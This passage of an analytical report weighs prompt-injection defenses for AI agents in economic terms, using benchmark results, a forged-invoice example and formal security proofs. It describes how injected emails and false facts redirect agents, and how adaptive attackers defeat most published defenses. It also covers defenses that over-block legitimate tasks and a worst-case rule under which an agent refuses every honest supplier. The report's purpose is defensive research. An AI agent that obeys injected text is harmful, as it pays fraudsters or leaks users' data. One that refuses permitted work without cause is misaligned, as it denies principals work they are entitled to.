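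The narrower spread has a cause specific to dealers. A dealer with too much currency lowers its prices to attract buyers. If an informed client buys, the price tends to rise afterwards, which increases the value of what the dealer still holds. This makes holding the currency less risky, so the dealer can offer ordinary clients better prices. When informed clients instead profit by trading quickly on slightly outdated quotes, the dealer has to widen the spread for ordinary clients as well.

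An agent holds no inventory, so Glosten and Milgrom's simpler model is closer to its position. Suppose 10 of a dealer's 100 customers are informed, and the dealer quotes everyone 45 and 55. If it could identify 80 of the 90 liquidity traders, it could trade with them at 50 with no spread. But half of the remaining 20 customers would be informed, so the dealer would have to quote them 25 and 75 or worse. The ten liquidity traders among them would then leave, given the tolerances assumed earlier, and the market for unidentified customers would close.

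The same happens with the 160 requests to change bank details. Suppose 120 of the 152 honest suppliers start using an authenticated channel, such as a portal with a secure login, and one of the eight forgers breaks into a supplier's account there. With the earlier values of $20 for G and $3 for a call, the agent's best responses are:

| | All requests together | Authenticated channel | Everything else |
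|---|---|---|---|
| Honest requests | 152 | 120 | 32 |
| Forged requests | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| Hostile share (q) | 5% | 0.8% | 18% |
| If a forgery costs $200 | Call | Act | Call |
| If a forgery costs $10,000 | Call | Call | Call |
| If a forgery costs $10,000 and calls pass 1% of forgeries | Call | Call | Refuse |

Authentication saves the most on small requests, where the agent can stop calling to check on known senders and call only about the rest. For a $10,000 payment, the call is worthwhile even if only one request in 121 comes from a compromised account. The agent could skip it only if fewer than about one authenticated request in 3,300 were forged.

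In the last row, the company refuses all 32 honest suppliers who stay with email. They have done nothing differently, but the other honest suppliers have left email while the forgers remain. Barzykin and colleagues argue that a dealer shouldn't necessarily avoid its informed clients, because small trades with them lose little and help the dealer judge where the price is heading. An agent can similarly learn from occasional calls about emails it would otherwise refuse, and it can use those calls to invite honest suppliers to the portal.

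## What do current defenses cost in usefulness?

Most published defenses against prompt injection reduce the influence of everything that arrives through a tool, without trying to find out who wrote it. An honest supplier's email therefore gets the same treatment as a forger's. As a result, the agent completes fewer tasks, and the size of the drop varies greatly with the kind of task.

### What the two main benchmarks test

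AgentDojo has 97 tasks in banking, travel, workplace messaging and office work. In a typical one, the user asks the agent to pay a bill saved in a file. The agent can tell from the request alone that it must read the file and then send money. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only six of the 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan because of something it reads, and that the average task takes about 3.5 steps. A defense can therefore do well on AgentDojo by making the agent follow its first plan and ignore every instruction it reads later.

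Li and colleagues built their own benchmark, also called AgentDyn, to remove this shortcut. Its 60 tasks cover shopping, software projects on GitHub and everyday chores, and take 7.1 steps on average. In each task, the agent must revise its plan along the way and follow at least one helpful instruction from a third party. For example, a checkout page might carry an instruction to log in first, and the shop might then email a one-time code. Attack text appears only where an outsider could plausibly put it, such as in an advertising banner.

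They combined the tasks with attacks to make 560 test cases and tried ten defenses. Nine of these work with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model:

| Defense | What it does | Completed, no attack | Completed, under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | Marks tool results as untrusted | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| Prompt sandwich | Repeats the user's request after each tool result | 63.3% | 56.1% | 31.2% |
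| Prompt Guard 2 | Withholds tool results that look like attacks | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| PIGuard | Same | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| ProtectAI detector | Same | 0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Tool filter | Picks the permitted tools at the start | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| Progent | Checks each tool call against permissions that it updates | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | Plans at the start, then reviews departures from the plan | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
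| CaMeL | Writes the whole plan as a program at the start | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Most of the agents with low attack success rates hardly did anything. DRIFT is the main exception, but it still cut the number of completed tasks by almost half. Li and colleagues chose older models because developers have probably trained newer ones on the standard attack used in the study.

### Marking untrusted text

Spotlighting puts special delimiters around tool results to mark them as untrusted. A prompt sandwich repeats the user's request after each tool result, so that the latest instruction in the context is the user's. With both defenses, the model itself determines how much to discount the tool results, and the developer can't set the amount.

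Marking usually has little effect on either usefulness or attack success. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, tested seven defenses on five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5. Without a defense, the agents completed 95.3% of tasks when not under attack, and 17.0% of attacks succeeded. With spotlighting, they completed 98.7% of tasks and 15.6% of attacks succeeded. With a sandwich, the figures were 98.5% and 10.4%.

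Stronger wording can stop more attacks, but its effect on usefulness is hard to predict. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested command-line agents with prompts that explicitly warned about injected instructions. The warnings cut attack success from 58.2% to 14.3% on a set of tasks where agents had been especially vulnerable. Task completion rose by 42 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite but fell by 17 for Gemma 3 12B.

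### Detectors

A detector is usually a small model trained on examples of attacks and ordinary text. It scores each tool result. If the score passes a threshold, the software withholds the whole result from the agent; otherwise, the agent receives the result with no discount for risk.

Withholding results that a detector flags can deprive the agent of useful information even when the detector is right. Prompt Guard 2 did not reduce task completion on AgentDyn when there was no attack, but completion fell to 20.8% under attack because the withheld results also contained facts the agent needed. More than a quarter of the attacks still worked. PIGuard and the ProtectAI detector, by contrast, often mistook helpful instructions for attacks.

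Such over-blocking also occurs on AgentDojo. In *CounterSteer*, Russinovich (2026) found that PIGuard and a filter based on the language model DeBERTa preserved only 47% to 63% of normal task completion on three fairly capable models. Both preserved 92% on Llama 3.1 8B, but that model finished only about a quarter of the tasks to begin with. Testing on a weak agent can therefore hide how much a defense reduces usefulness.

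Removing only the suspicious passage preserves much more usefulness than withholding the whole document. DRIFT includes a component that removes such passages, and Zhang and colleagues tested it separately. Agents using it completed 98.0% of tasks without an attack and 93.3% under attack, while undefended agents completed 83.7% under attack. Attacks on the defended agents succeeded 6.6% of the time.

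General-purpose safety filters helped less. Llama Guard and Qwen Guard, which screen conversations for harmful content, left attack success at about 44% in Nguyen and colleagues' tests.

### Training the model

SecAlign changes the model itself. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, illustrate the training with a request for a recipe, where the untrusted data is the word "omelette":

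1. The developer inserts an unrelated instruction into the data, such as a question about the origins of yoga.
2. The developer pairs a preferred answer (the recipe) with a rejected one (the history of yoga).
3. Training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, while keeping the model close to its original form.

For each pair, training minimises

−log σ(β(r₁ − r₂))

Here r₁ is the logarithm of how many times more likely the trained model is to give the preferred answer than the original model is, and r₂ is the same for the rejected answer. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly training resists changes to the model. The model learns to give almost no weight to instructions in the data channel while still using the facts there.

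*SecAlign* (2024) reported that its method preserved usefulness, but did not present the method as a complete solution. Chen and colleagues found large losses in usefulness when they applied it to bigger models and agent tasks. The original training always placed the injected instruction at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In AgentDojo, the last instruction was often the user's own request, and the model returned an empty answer.

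Chen and colleagues fixed this by putting about half of the injections at the beginning. They also took the example answers from the model being trained, because the originals came from an older model. Without the first change, the trained Llama 3.3 70B completed 15.5% of AgentDojo tasks. With both changes, it completed 84.5%, compared with 59.8% for the untrained model. Attack success fell from 14.7% to 1.9%.

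In later studies, "SecAlign" usually refers to this improved version, Meta-SecAlign. It is also the model that, in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's test, often replied to emails it had only been asked to summarise.

### Gates and steering inside the model

Language models contain many "attention heads", each of which determines how much every earlier token contributes when the model processes a new one. In October 2026, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, proposed adding a learned gate to each head. Normally, a head gives token j a weight proportional to exp(sⱼ), where sⱼ is a relevance score. With the gate, the weight becomes proportional to

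σ(g) × exp(sⱼ)

where g depends on whether the token is trusted. Suppose a user's request and an injected instruction have equal scores, and their gates are 1 and 0.1. The request then gets 10/11 of the attention they share, or 91%, instead of half. Because each head has its own gates, one that picks up instructions can nearly ignore a web page while another still reads it for facts. Training sets only 46,080 numbers in Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 349 million for SecAlign.

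A gate comes closer than the other defenses to a graded discount, but the size of that discount depends on the channel the text came through, not on q or the stakes.

Shilov and colleagues compared the two methods on Llama 3.3 70B:

| Benchmark | Measure | No defense | SecAlign | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Completed, no attack | 53.7% | 67.0% | 58.5% |
| AgentDojo | Completed, under attack | 36.2% | 63.9% | 52.4% |
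| AgentDojo | Attack success | 23.1% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| AgentDyn | Completed, no attack | 33.7% | 41.7% | 18.3% |
| AgentDyn | Completed, under attack | 30.9% | 38.3% | 18.4% |
| AgentDyn | Attack success | 18.5% | 5.4% | 1.4% |

On AgentDojo, both defenses made the agent safer and more useful. On AgentDyn, the gates cut the number of completed tasks by almost half, probably because they treat every tool result as untrusted, including the helpful instructions that AgentDyn's tasks depend on. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that strictly separating instructions from data doesn't suit tasks like installing software, where the agent has to follow someone else's directions.

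That can't be the whole explanation, because SecAlign also trains the model to ignore instructions in tool results, yet its completion rate rose. On a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, the two methods did about equally well on AgentDyn. No one has explained why SecAlign makes Llama more useful, which Shilov and colleagues call an unexpected side effect.

The set-up around a model also affects these figures. When Li and colleagues ran AgentDyn, Llama completed 10.0% of tasks without a defense and 55.0% with SecAlign, a gain of 45 points, compared with 8 in the later study.

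Both defenses cause problems that these two benchmarks don't measure. When Shilov and colleagues put one worked example before each school mathematics problem, the SecAlign model's accuracy was 2.0%, compared with 93.7% for the original model and 93.2% for the model with gates. The SecAlign model often answered the example instead of the question. On an email benchmark, SecAlign raised attack success from 2.1% to 12.7%, partly because the model tended to send emails nobody had asked for. The gates reduced how often GPT-OSS-20B warned the user about an injection, from 11.0% to 3.1%.

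Russinovich's CounterSteer is a related approach that requires no model training. He compared the model's internal activity when it followed an embedded instruction with its activity when it did not. The average difference gives a direction in the model's internal state, and the software subtracts a fixed multiple of that direction at every token of a tool result. Across five models, attack success on AgentDojo fell from 10–49% to 0.6–7.9%, while the models kept 93–100% of their normal task completion. The loss in completion was again larger on AgentDyn, where GPT-OSS-20B kept about 90% and GLM-4.5-Air about 79%.

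### Fixing the plan before reading

CaMeL limits what untrusted text can do even if it fools a model. The system works in three stages:

1. A model that sees only the user's request writes a program that lists the tool calls and how the result of one feeds into the next. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes the language as a restricted form of Python.
2. As the program runs, a second model with no access to tools extracts any information needed from untrusted text, such as the amount on an invoice.
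3. The software labels each value with its source. Before every tool call, it checks the labels against a policy, which might require the recipient of a payment to come from a trusted record.

An injection can change a value but can't add a step. This is a complete discount on instructions, with a separate rule for data.

CaMeL's developers reported a small drop in task completion on AgentDojo, from 84% without it to 77% with it. Later tests on other tasks found a much larger drop. Li and colleagues measured zero completion on AgentDyn with all four models they tried, and Zhang and colleagues measured 13.3% completion and 1.3% attack success on their own tasks. Zhang and colleagues had to write CaMeL's policies for those tasks, so better policies might have improved the results somewhat. The problem on AgentDyn is more basic, because CaMeL writes its program before anyone has seen the page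 that asks the customer to log in.

Information-flow control doesn't need a complete plan. The software labels data as trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from untrusted data inherits the label. Under the policy of FIDES, a system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), an agent that has untrusted text in its context may not take consequential actions. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compares this policy with two others on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o:

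| Policy | Completed, no attack | Completed, under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0% | 56.9% | 25.2% |
| Tool filter | 72.4% | 63.5% | 4.2% |
| FIDES policy | 32.2% | 31.0% | 1.5% |
| Check each action's origin | 57.3% | 49.4% | 1.7% |

The last policy checks whether the user requested the action and whether its target came from an acceptable source, much like the source and authorization checks that Xu and colleagues proposed. The agent may still act after reading untrusted text. Its task completion rate was 25 percentage points higher than under the FIDES policy, with nearly the same attack success rate, so most of the extra task failures under FIDES came with almost no gain in security.

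The tool filter reduces usefulness much more on some tasks than on others. With the same model, it reduced task completion from 79.0% to 72.4% on AgentDojo and from 53.3% to 8.3% on AgentDyn. The filter chooses tools based only on the user's request, so it may block the email tool before the agent learns that it needs an emailed login code.

When FIDES's developers tested it, they labelled a data field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack targeted it. A company doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use, so it would probably have to distrust more of them and block more legitimate work.

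Comparing an action with a trusted record can avoid over-blocking. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that help run computer networks. Without a defense, agents took unsafe actions in 82.5% of attacks. Banning configuration changes reduced this to 5%, but it also blocked every change the company had approved. A defense that looked up each proposed change in the company's approval records allowed no unsafe action in 240 attacks and let through every approved change. This check happens outside the agent, and it works only if attackers can't edit the records. The test included only ten approved changes, each tried with three small models.

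### Attacks that stay within the task

Restricting an agent's tools does little to stop an attacker who wants it to use a permitted tool with the wrong details. Zhang and colleagues built 90 such cases. In one, the agent settles a dispute over a damaged item. The user has told it to base the refund on the order record, which shows $899.99, but the buyer's evidence contains text meant to raise the refund to $1,074.99. The attacker might tell the agent to pay that sum or falsely state that it is the authorised total.

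| Defense | Completed, no attack | Success of direct instructions | Success of false statements about the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% | 15.0% | 18.6% |
| Spotlighting | 98.7% | 12.7% | 18.9% |
| Prompt sandwich | 98.5% | 6.3% | 15.8% |
| DRIFT's removal of suspicious text | 98.0% | 2.4% | 12.1% |
| Progent | 74.9% | 12.4% | 18.1% |
| CaMeL | 13.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

Progent lowered completion by about 20 points and stopped hardly any of these attacks, because issuing refunds is part of the agent's job. DRIFT's component removed most direct instructions but missed many false statements, which look like ordinary evidence. A company that judged the component by direct instructions alone would underestimate the remaining risk by a factor of five.

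The forged invoice email is even harder than the refund cases, where the agent could look up the right answer in a record the user had named. A supplier's new account number may not appear in any record the company holds.

### What adaptive attackers did

Most of the attack success rates above come from fixed attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defenses against attackers who could revise their text to beat each defense. Some of the defenses were meant to stop prompt injection, and others to stop users from getting harmful content from a model. Attack success was near zero in most of the original evaluations, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses.

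| Defense | Attack success, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwich | Above 95% |
| ProtectAI detector | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | 71% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 96% |

Spotlighting and sandwiching had held the success rate of fixed attacks to as little as 1%, and Meta-SecAlign had held it to 2%. Nasr and colleagues also compared their automated search, on some scenarios, with human attackers from a contest with over 500 participants. The search broke 69% of those scenarios, and the humans collectively broke all of them.

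Once attackers learn to get past a defense such as PIGuard, it loses most of its benefit, but a company that uses it will still lose just as many honest tasks.

Some newer defenses have resisted attacks better. Shilov and colleagues trained language models to write attacks and tried each one on several targets. The best attacker succeeded 99% of the time against undefended Llama 3.3 70B, 82% against SecAlign and 1% against the gates. On GPT-OSS-20B, the figures were 97%, 85% and 10%. The low figures may overstate how well the gates work, because an attacker trained directly against them succeeded too rarely to learn much. In another test, attackers with full access to the model's internals could still break half of the cases with gates, but they needed about three times as much computation as without gates.

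CounterSteer reduced an adaptive attacker's success rate on GPT-OSS-20B from 67% to about 18%. It was less effective when the attacker only wanted to change a detail in a legitimate action. A search through 24 wordings per case found a successful one in 13 of 18 cases, compared with all 18 without the defense.

Defenses that control actions from outside the model have had less of this testing. Narisetty and colleagues attacked Progent with text designed to make it grant extra permissions. The attack succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for a standard attack, though they caution that their attack may have been weak. The loss of usefulness was clearer, as Progent reduced task completion under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% on the small model they used.

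### When a defense starts to pay

A defense that loses tasks is worthwhile only if attacks are common enough. Let u be the share of tasks the agent completes without an attack, v the share it completes under attack and a the attack success rate. A completed task is worth G, a successful attack costs L, and a failed task counts as zero. If q is the share of tasks in which the agent meets an attack, a task is worth on average

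(1 − q)uG + q(vG − aL)

Using the subscript 0 for the undefended agent and 1 for the defended one, the defense pays when

q > (u₀ − u₁)G / [(u₀ − u₁)G − (v₀ − v₁)G + (a₀ − a₁)L]

With the invoice values of $20 for G and $10,000 for L, the gates on AgentDyn cost 0.154 × $20, or $3.08 per task, in lost completions when there is no attack. Under attack, they lose $2.50 of completed work per task but save 0.171 × $10,000, or $1,710. The gates are therefore worth using when q is above 3.08/(3.08 − 2.50 + 1,710), or about 0.18%. If a successful attack cost only $200, the break-even point would be 8.9%.

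But the company could also use SecAlign, which beats the undefended model at any q on these figures. The table gives the average value per task for all three, with L at $10,000:

| Share of tasks with an attack (q) | No defense | SecAlign | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $6.74 | $8.34 | $3.66 |
| 0.1% | $4.89 | $7.80 | $3.52 |
| 0.5% | −$2.51 | $5.64 | $2.96 |
| 1% | −$11.77 | $2.93 | $2.26 |
| 2% | −$30.27 | −$2.47 | $0.86 |
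| 3% | −$48.78 | −$7.88 | −$0.54 |

The gates are the safer defense, but they are the best choice only when q is between about 1.2% and 2.6%. Below that range SecAlign is better, and above it even the agent with gates loses money, so the company shouldn't give it these tasks.

That range widens if attackers adapt. In Shilov and colleagues' test with trained attackers, attacks succeeded 82% of the time against SecAlign and 1% against the gates. At those rates, the gates would be the best choice from about 0.06% to 3.7%. This result is only illustrative because the test used a different benchmark.

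A more resistant model makes the gates less worthwhile. If only 2% of attacks succeeded without a defense, and the gates reduced this to 1.4% but lowered completion by the same amount as before, they would be worth using only when q was above about 5%. A company that switches to a stronger model should therefore check whether its old defenses are still worth keeping.

These values of q are per task. If a task involves reading ten inputs from strangers, a q of 1% means roughly one hostile input in a thousand.

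### What the benchmarks leave out

Defenses also take time and money, which completion rates don't measure. In the AgentDojo comparison of policies, every run repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results. Runs averaged 5.9 seconds with no further protection, 7.7 with the check on each action's origin, and 10.2 with the FIDES policy. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, and that Progent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task in their own test.

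Extra safeguards can more than double the cost of model use. In one evaluation of agents that operate a computer screen, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that model use cost $5.40 with CaMeL and $11.57 with an added consistency check. A few extra seconds or cents hardly matter when an agent handles a $20 invoice, but they might when it sorts thousands of routine messages.

The benchmarks also tend not to let agents ask anyone for help. In early runs of AgentDyn, agents often stopped to ask for the user's confirmation, so Li and colleagues told them to finish every task without it. This made the scores comparable, but it ruled out the response that would often be best under the rule for acting, checking or refusing. In practice, an agent whose defense makes it fail a task on AgentDyn might instead ask the user a question that takes ten seconds to answer, or hundreds of questions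 that the user stops reading.

Completion rates also count all failures the same. An agent that reports it can't pay an invoice leaves the company better off than one that pays the wrong amount and reports success, yet both score zero. A blocked agent may be more likely to report its failure, so completion rates may overstate how much blocking reduces usefulness.

A benchmark's task list also stays fixed, whereas people stop delegating work to an agent that often fails. Suppose reviewing each result takes $4 of staff time. Based on the AgentDyn figures without attacks, a task is worth $6.74 to the company before review if the agent has no defense, and $3.66 with the gates. The undefended agent would be worth using, but with the gates the company would do the work by hand. It would then lose the agent's whole contribution, which is more than the drop in completion suggests.

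None of these studies measured how much work people take back from agents. A company could easily miss this in its own records, because people are likely to take back the tasks that the defense blocks most often. The completion rate, measured only on the remaining tasks, would then rise, and the defense would appear to reduce usefulness very little.

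## Should the risk be priced, or ruled out by design?

The break-even calculations for defenses treat a successful attack as a loss to weigh against completed work. Some security researchers reject that approach, arguing that an attacker who can keep trying will find whatever gap a defense leaves, so untrusted text should never be able to trigger a harmful action. Companies that sell agents mostly treat attacks as a risk to reduce and monitor, although in 2026 they have emphasized hard limits more.

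### The case for ruling it out

In *How to stop AI's "lethal trifecta"*, Willison (2025) responds to an *Economist* article that urged AI developers to think like Victorian engineers, who built in spare strength because they could not trust their iron. He objects that this doesn't work for security, where "99% is a failing grade", because bad iron fails more or less at random, while an attacker looks for the remaining 1%. He is mainly concerned with data theft, which requires an agent that can see private data, read untrusted content and send information out. He would remove one of these three abilities, usually the last.

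Schneier and Raghavan (2025), in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, suspect that prompt injection is unsolvable in today's language models, which have no way to mark which tokens carry authority. They think a developer can have only two of speed, intelligence and security. In a January 2026 article quoted by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, they wrote that resistance to prompt injection "requires fundamental advances in AI science".

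Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, they propose six narrower designs that developers could build in the meantime. In all six, once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any consequential action. In the simplest design, the model only picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results.

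For the invoice email, pricing leads to much the same conclusion as Willison's maxim. As in the earlier example, stopping 99% of forgeries won't deter a forger who spends $5 on each attempt at a $10,000 payment. But if a successful forgery were worth only $100, each $5 attempt would bring in $1 on average, so the attacker would lose money. The maxim fits valuable targets that are cheap to attack, but is too strict for targets that aren't worth an attacker's effort.

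Even the strict designs leave some risk to price. In one of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' examples, a user asks an agent to email today's schedule to his boss. Before it reads anything, the agent fixes its two steps, reading the calendar and sending the email. Text planted in the calendar can't add a step or change the recipient, but it can change the email's contents. In another example, separate models each read one file and report only whether it is an invoice. Text in a hostile file can still cause a model to count it as an invoice, though the file's author could get the same result by supplying an invoice.

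### The case for reducing it

In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI says prompt injection, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and aims to make attacks harder and more expensive. It trained a language model to attack its browser agent. In one case, this model came up with an email that made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked only for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI then used such attacks to train a more resistant version of the agent.

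When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it reported that an adaptive attacker succeeded in 1.4% of attempts against its browser extension with new safeguards. It wrote that a 1% rate "still represents meaningful risk", but in the same announcement it opened the extension to all subscribers on one of its paid plans. This was a decision to price the risk, though Anthropic did not publish a calculation of the losses it expected.

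Both companies have since emphasized limits on what a deceived agent can do. OpenAI observes in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble ordinary social engineering. Recognizing them is as hard as recognizing a lie, often without the necessary context, so OpenAI also tries to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* separates the likelihood of a failure from the harm it could do. Training has reduced the likelihood, but the possible harm grows as agents get more access. Anthropic recommends restricting the agent's environment first and shaping the model's behavior second, because any probabilistic defense will miss some attacks.

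The two sides now disagree more about how many actions hard limits should cover, and whether those limits should apply by default, than about whether to have them.

### What a proof covers

A hard limit is most convincing when someone can prove what it prevents. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives such proofs for leaks of a user's data.

An older standard, noninterference, requires that nothing an attacker sees depends on the user's secrets. That would rule out a useful assistant that tells people when its user is free. Dongol instead compares the real agent with a reference agent. Both follow the same plan, fixed before they read anything untrusted, and have the same monitor, a program that allows or refuses each tool call. The only difference is that the model in the reference agent never obeys untrusted text.

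An agent leaks the difference between two sets of user secrets if the attacker sees different results from two runs that have the same attacker text and differ only in those secrets. An agent is relatively secure if the reference agent can leak every difference that the real one can, starting from the same memory and trusted inputs, though the reference agent may need different text from the attacker.

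Suppose a user lets her agent send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. If the agent obeys an injected instruction to send the calendar, it still passes, because the attacker could have gotten the calendar by asking for a meeting. If the injection also makes the agent send a password reset code, the agent fails, because the reference agent never sends that code to anyone.

Dongol's main theorem is that an agent is relatively secure, whatever its plan, if a monitor permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call as soon as the agent reads untrusted text. This holds against an attacker who sees the content and order of the agent's messages but not their timing. The proof assumes that each injection causes a single tool call and that the model follows injections on a schedule fixed in advance. The proof has been verified in Isabelle, a proof-checking program.

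If the monitor withdraws the email tool even a moment after the agent reads a hostile message, an injected call can leak whatever is already in memory.

Approvals need similar care. If a user's approval covers whatever email is sent next, an injected call can use it up to send private data, and the user's own reply never goes out. If she approves the exact message, an injected call can only send that message, so the attacker may learn something from the timing but not from the content.

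The proofs apply to a real system only if it meets seven assumptions:

1. Trusted software runs the plan, so the model cannot skip or change a step.
2. The model has no way around the monitor, which rules in turn on each tool call and each attempt to read an untrusted source.
3. Untrusted text reaches the model only after the monitor has allowed the agent to read it.
4. Refused requests have no effect that the attacker can see.
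5. The attacker cannot see the monitor's state or the agent's internal steps.
6. A new session clears everything the model retains from untrusted text.
7. The attacker cannot write to trusted sources, which excludes a calendar that accepts outsiders' invitations.

The framework does not cover attacks that leak nothing, such as a redirected payment, so it offers no protection against the forged invoice email. It also does not cover agents whose model chooses each step as it goes, and many general-purpose agents work this way.

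Passing the test doesn't make an agent useful, because a monitor that refuses every request also passes. The test also doesn't limit how much an attacker learns at once. Suppose the reference agent tells anyone whether their guess at a secret is right. Since an attacker could guess any value, the reference agent's answers can distinguish any two secrets, so an agent passes even if an injection makes it send the whole secret in one message. Dongol gives a stricter definition that rejects this case.

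A security proof replaces uncertainty about how the model will behave with uncertainty about whether the deployment meets the proof's assumptions. If there is a 1% chance that an attacker can exploit a broken assumption, and a leak would cost $1 million, a company still faces an expected loss of up to $10,000.

### Where to compute the discount

Pricing has a weakness that a proof about the monitor avoids. If the model that reads a hostile email also estimates q, the attacker can write the email to persuade the model that q is low. Schneier and Raghavan make this objection to all self-checking by AI systems, because the checks rely on mechanisms that the attacker has corrupted.

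A company can reduce the problem by computing the discount in ordinary software. When the agent proposes a payment, the software receives the amount and account number, compares the account with the supplier's file, and looks up the hostile share for that kind of request. The email may lead the agent to propose the payment, but it can't change any of those figures. This also avoids the errors Chu and Huang found in models that chose badly even when given exact probabilities.

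The software can use the model's risk estimate as long as it only increases q. If the company's records give 5% and the model estimates 40%, the software uses 40%. If the email leads the model to estimate 0.01%, the software still uses 5% and orders the phone call. This rule prevents the company from acting on a low estimate even when it is correct, but the company loses little, because the models tested so far are not nearly reliable enough to justify skipping the call.

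An attacker could still make the model suspicious of honest suppliers, but this would cost the company at most $20 for each honest email it refused, compared with $10,000 for each forgery it paid.

The approach works best for actions that software can check. A program can look up an account number, but it can't easily tell whether an outgoing email contains a damaging falsehood.

### Who pays for the losses

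A dealer covers its losses to informed traders with gains from other customers, but an agent's principal has no such customers and bears both the fraud losses and the cost of the precautions.

However, the principal gains from honest inputs, and the rule for acting, checking or refusing already weighs those gains against the losses. But a small company may not receive enough honest invoices for the average to be a reliable guide. If it gains $20 from each one, it needs 500 to make up for one $10,000 forgery. A company that receives 50 a year would need ten years, and could go out of business before then. It should be more cautious than the average alone would justify, or pay someone else to take the risk.

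In *Quantifying Trust*, Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026) propose a payment standard for the second option. They point out that users now typically pay an agent's fee in advance and bear any losses, and that people who cannot limit their losses will delegate only low-stakes tasks. Under the proposal, a third party holds the fee until someone verifies the work. If the agent must handle the user's money, the user can also buy cover from an underwriter, who prices the risk, may require a deposit from the agent's provider, and repays the user if the agent fails in an agreed way. Two of the seven researchers work at t54, the company that hosts the standard's code.

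An underwriter can spread losses over many customers, as a dealer does. Suppose each of 10,000 companies has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $10,000 in a year. A $10 premium from each company covers the expected losses, but not the underwriter's costs and profit.

But the underwriter also faces the dealer's problem. If a tenth of the companies have stopped phoning suppliers and now face a risk of 1 in 20, the break-even premium for everyone rises to $59. Careful companies, whose expected loss is still $10, may refuse to pay that. If they all leave, the premium rises to $500. The underwriter can prevent this by requiring the phone calls or by charging more to companies that skip them, so it must be able to observe which precautions its customers take.

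### Losses that arrive together

Spreading the risk works only if the losses are largely independent. Suppose a million people each use an agent that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $10 in a given month. The average total loss is $1,000 a month whether the failures are independent or shared, but the possible outcomes are very different:

| | Independent failures | One shared failure |
|---|---|---|
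| Average monthly loss | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Typical month | $700 to $1,300 | $0 |
| Worst plausible month | About $1,500 | $10 million |
| Standard deviation | $100 | About $100,000 |

An underwriter with $2,000 in reserve could cover almost any month of independent failures, but a single shared failure would bankrupt it. Real failures probably fall between these two cases. Many agents run on the same few models, and one attack template in Gray Swan's public competition worked on nine models.

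Each user faces the same chance of the same $10 loss in both columns, so a price based on one user's risk can't reflect the difference. The company that runs the agents, or an underwriter, has to account for it, either by holding larger reserves or by limiting how much can be lost before someone steps in. If a shared attack spreads evenly over a day and the company shuts off payments after an hour, about 42,000 users lose $10 each, or roughly $420,000 in total instead of $10 million. A rule that holds every payment to a new account for a day would give the company time to stop nearly all of the attack's payments.

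Correlation is a good reason for such limits, but it doesn't show that proofs are better than pricing. A bug in a monitor shared by a million agents would also affect all of them at once. Anthropic reports that widely used isolation software has held up in its products, while the parts the company built itself have failed.

### When the hostile share is unknown

The rule needs a value for q, and for a new kind of input a company may have no basis for one. *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989) describes a decision rule from economics for this situation. The decision-maker considers a set of probabilities, finds the worst expected result of each option over that set, and chooses the option whose worst expected result is best.

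Acting and checking both become less valuable to an agent as q rises, so the worst case is always the highest q in the set. If a company thinks q for an emailed change of bank details is between 1% and 20%, a phone call is worth at least $13, while acting could lose $1,984 on average. The agent should call, as it would under the ordinary rule.

If the company admits that q could be anything from 0 to 1, an agent following the worst-case rule will refuse, since refusing never loses anything. It would turn away every honest supplier and, like the closed market, never collect the evidence needed to narrow the range. Another approach, usually credited to the statistician Leonard Savage, minimises the largest possible regret, which is the difference in payoff between the chosen option and the best one in hindsight.

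| Response | Value if honest | Value if forged | Worst value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | $20 | −$10,000 | −$10,000 | $10,000 |
| Call that catches every forgery | $17 | −$3 | −$3 | $3 |
| Call that passes 1% of forgeries | $17 | −$103 | −$103 | $103 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 | $20 |

Under the regret rule, the company should call even when it knows nothing about q, provided the call is a perfect check. If the call passes 1% of forgeries, the company should refuse under both rules. Ignorance of q therefore doesn't always favour refusal, but it makes the quality of the check more important.

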